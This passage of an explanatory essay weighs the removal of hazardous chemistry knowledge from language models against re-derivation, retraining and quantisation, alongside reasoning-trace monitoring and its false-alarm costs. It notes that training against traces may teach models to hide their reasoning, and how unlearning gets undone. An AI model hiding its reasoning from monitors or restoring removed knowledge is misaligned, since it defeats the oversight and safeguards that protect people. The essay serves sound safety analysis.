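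Models are also becoming able to do more reasoning without writing it down, as the mathematics test of Astra suggested. In a test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Claude Opus 4.5 linked three facts without written reasoning and made no mistakes, and linked four with over 75% accuracy. The prompt supplied the facts in tables and repeated them, so the test measured the model's ability to link facts, not its knowledge of them. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks. It roughly estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra can complete tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes half the time. The same researchers had earlier forecast only that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

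The argument for monitoring is therefore stronger for some removed facts than for others. A strong model might work out the banana ester's two ingredients from its name without writing anything down, but it would probably still need a long trace to work out a dozen-step synthesis with alternatives to compare at each step. If a developer penalises a model in training for what its traces contain, the model may learn to hide its reasoning instead of changing its behaviour, as Davies and Bearman also warn. Stopping a suspicious trace while the model is in use doesn't create pressure to hide reasoning, as long as the developer doesn't train on the result.

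Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI checks all of Astra's tool use outside the company for misaligned behaviour, not hazardous chemistry, and reports a "significant compute cost". False alarms would add to the expense. Suppose one request in a million is a real attempt to make a weapon, and a monitor flags 99% of these attempts but also 0.1% of harmless requests. In a million requests, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and, most likely, one true one. These rates are invented, but a chemistry monitor would have the same problem because legitimate and hazardous syntheses look alike.

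### What filtering achieves against retraining

Nobody can monitor an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the argument about explicit reasoning doesn't apply to such models. Removing facts still helps, because it makes the missing knowledge harder to train back in.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood a record 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of retraining, but they say this is "not a very large amount". One such attempt took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. Anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues think that suitable text may be the real bottleneck. The WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they are fairly harmless. A collection of truly hazardous material might be much harder to assemble, although nobody knows how good it would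 have to be.

Filtering also survives ordinary use better than methods applied after training. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. People also often compress open-weight models to fit on smaller computers by storing each weight less precisely. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), which includes tests on hazardous chemistry, reports that existing unlearning methods fail when each weight is stored in only four bits. A user who compresses a model this way could undo the unlearning by accident.

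In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to improve on filtering by also using the documents that the filter removes. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on educational web pages, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They used a classifier to rank the pages by medical content and removed the highest-ranked 20% of the text. Throughout training, after every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed pages to push the model away from medicine.

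They then retrained each model on medical papers until it could predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table shows how many millions of tokens this took.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
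| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, DETER required just over 20 times as many tokens as document filtering, and this advantage grew with every increase in model size. The harm to other knowledge was modest. In biology, the subject closest to medicine, the largest model lost somewhat more knowledge with DETER than with filtering alone, but less than with token filtering or RMU.

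The absolute numbers are small, though. Retraining undid every method, and even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the text the largest model originally trained on. O'Brien and colleagues' filter withstood 300 million tokens, but that doesn't show it is stronger than DETER, because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, which may mostly require relearning vocabulary and style, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions. When Glarou and Jaggi continued retraining well beyond their stopping point, the DETER models were still worse at medical questions than models with document filtering alone, though by then no worse than those with token filtering.

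Neither study tested whether a model could work out the missing facts by reasoning. If it can, a user doesn't need to retrain it to recover them, so the extra resistance to retraining is worth less.

### A formula for the benefit

A simple formula shows how these considerations combine:

benefit = share of misuse attempts that depend on the removed fact × chance that the fact is not recovered by any means

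An attempt depends on the fact if it would succeed with the fact and fail without it. The user might recover the fact by retraining the model or drawing out residual knowledge, by finding it in outside text, or by having the model re-derive it. If these three are independent, the chance that all of them fail is

(1 − a) × (1 − b) × (1 − c)

where a, b and c are the chances that each succeeds, in that order.

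The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 40% of attempts depend on the removed fact and that b, the chance of finding it in outside text, is 30%. Let a be 5% for a hosted model, whose owner controls retraining, and 40% for an open-weight one. For a hosted model with a 5% chance of re-deriving the fact, the benefit of removal, meaning the share of all attempts it would prevent, is 0.40 × 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.95, or about 25%. The next table repeats the calculation for more capable models.

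| Chance that the model re-derives the fact | Benefit, hosted model | Benefit, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 16% |
| 30% | 19% | 12% |
| 80% | 5% | 3% |

Removing facts and blocking the other routes both help less as models get better at re-derivation. Making an open-weight model as hard to retrain as a hosted one would raise the benefit of removal by 9 percentage points at the top of the table, but by only 2 at the bottom. Resistance to retraining like DETER's is therefore most useful in models that are poor at re-derivation.

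The table may overstate the benefit of removal for hosted models, because it leaves out their other safeguards. If refusals, screening and monitoring already stop nine attempts in ten, and are equally effective against the attempts that removal would prevent, then removal adds 2.5 percentage points in the top row instead of 25. An open-weight model may have no other effective safeguard, so removal still adds the full 16 points. Removal may therefore be more valuable for open-weight models, even though it is easier to undo there. For hosted models, it is more of a backup for when the other safeguards fail.

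Removal probably helps most with models that are good enough to use a hazardous fact but not good enough to work it out, rather than with the weakest ones. A very weak model might offer little help even with the fact intact, so few attempts would depend on it, and the first term in the formula would be close to zero.

Assuming independence probably makes removal look less useful than it is. Someone who can retrain a model is also likely to be good at finding papers and judging proposals, so the same people would tend to succeed by several routes, and more people would fail by every route. On the other hand, stronger models are better at searching as well as reasoning, so b should rise along with c.

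One finding seems to contradict the downward trend. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtering became more effective as models grew. The paper compared filtered models with unfiltered models that predicted medical text equally badly. At 1.8 billion parameters, the unfiltered model needed about one thirtieth of the training computation of a document-filtered model, and less than one seven-thousandth of that of a token-filtered model. These differences were smaller for smaller models. The token-filtered model also did little better than guessing on two medical exams, though it had lost only a little of its ability in biology.

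But these models were far too small to reason at length, so the trend shows only that filtering keeps working to stop models from learning facts, not what a much larger filtered model could infer. Medicine may also be a favourable case for filtering, because medical facts follow from general principles less often than chemical facts do.

### Adding other safeguards

A developer who worries about re-derivation could remove more of the surrounding chemistry. This would lower c directly, and it is the only option here that would also work on an open-weight model after its release, to the extent that it resists retraining. But it would also remove ordinary knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method for models built from many smaller networks, in which the developer moves hazardous knowledge into a few of the networks and deletes them before release. The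 other knowledge lost was mainly of adjacent subjects. In one test on biology, a model treated this way scored 59.8% on those subjects, and one treated with RMU, which removed target knowledge to a similar depth, scored 60.4%. Two very different methods did about the same damage, which suggests that it comes more from the overlap between the subjects than from the technique. Choosing the facts carefully, as in the minimum-cut experiments, limits the damage for family relationships, but chemistry has few rules that only a weapon-maker needs.

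Controlled access could spare verified users that loss. A company could keep a full version of the model for people such as medical researchers and give everyone else a version with the knowledge removed. *Beyond Data Filtering* proposes a way to do this without training two models. Its method confines the target knowledge to designated weights during training, and deleting those weights turns the full model into the restricted one. The paper tests the method only on harmless targets, the Spanish language and Wikipedia's biology articles, in simpler models than companies now release. The company would also have to check people's credentials and keep checking how they use the model, students and independent researchers may not qualify, and someone could steal the full version. Like the separate database discussed earlier, this arrangement doesn't prevent re-derivation.

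The token-filtering study found that a model can learn to refuse questions about a hazardous subject without knowing much about it. After training to refuse medical questions, models trained with medical tokens removed refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and they still answered other questions normally. Models with document filtering refused harmless questions nearly as often as medical ones. The researchers think the token-filtered models were recognising text unlike anything they had learned from. The token-filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, which could be a problem in chemistry, where a model would have to refuse questions about weapons but answer questions about pesticides.

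For hosted models, monitoring and the tool-level safeguards discussed earlier don't require removing knowledge from the model, and they can catch a re-derived synthesis as well as a recalled one. However, they require computing power and staff time to review alarms, they reduce users' privacy somewhat, and they work only within the company's own service.

Controls on materials and equipment cover more cases than removing facts from models, because they apply wherever the plan came from. Governments already run such controls under the international ban on chemical weapons, which requires member states to declare certain chemicals and accept inspections. The burden falls mostly on legitimate industry, since many of these chemicals have ordinary uses. The system also depends on suppliers in many countries applying the rules consistently. Better models don't weaken these controls as directly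 as they weaken fact removal, because a person with a correct synthesis still has to obtain the materials.
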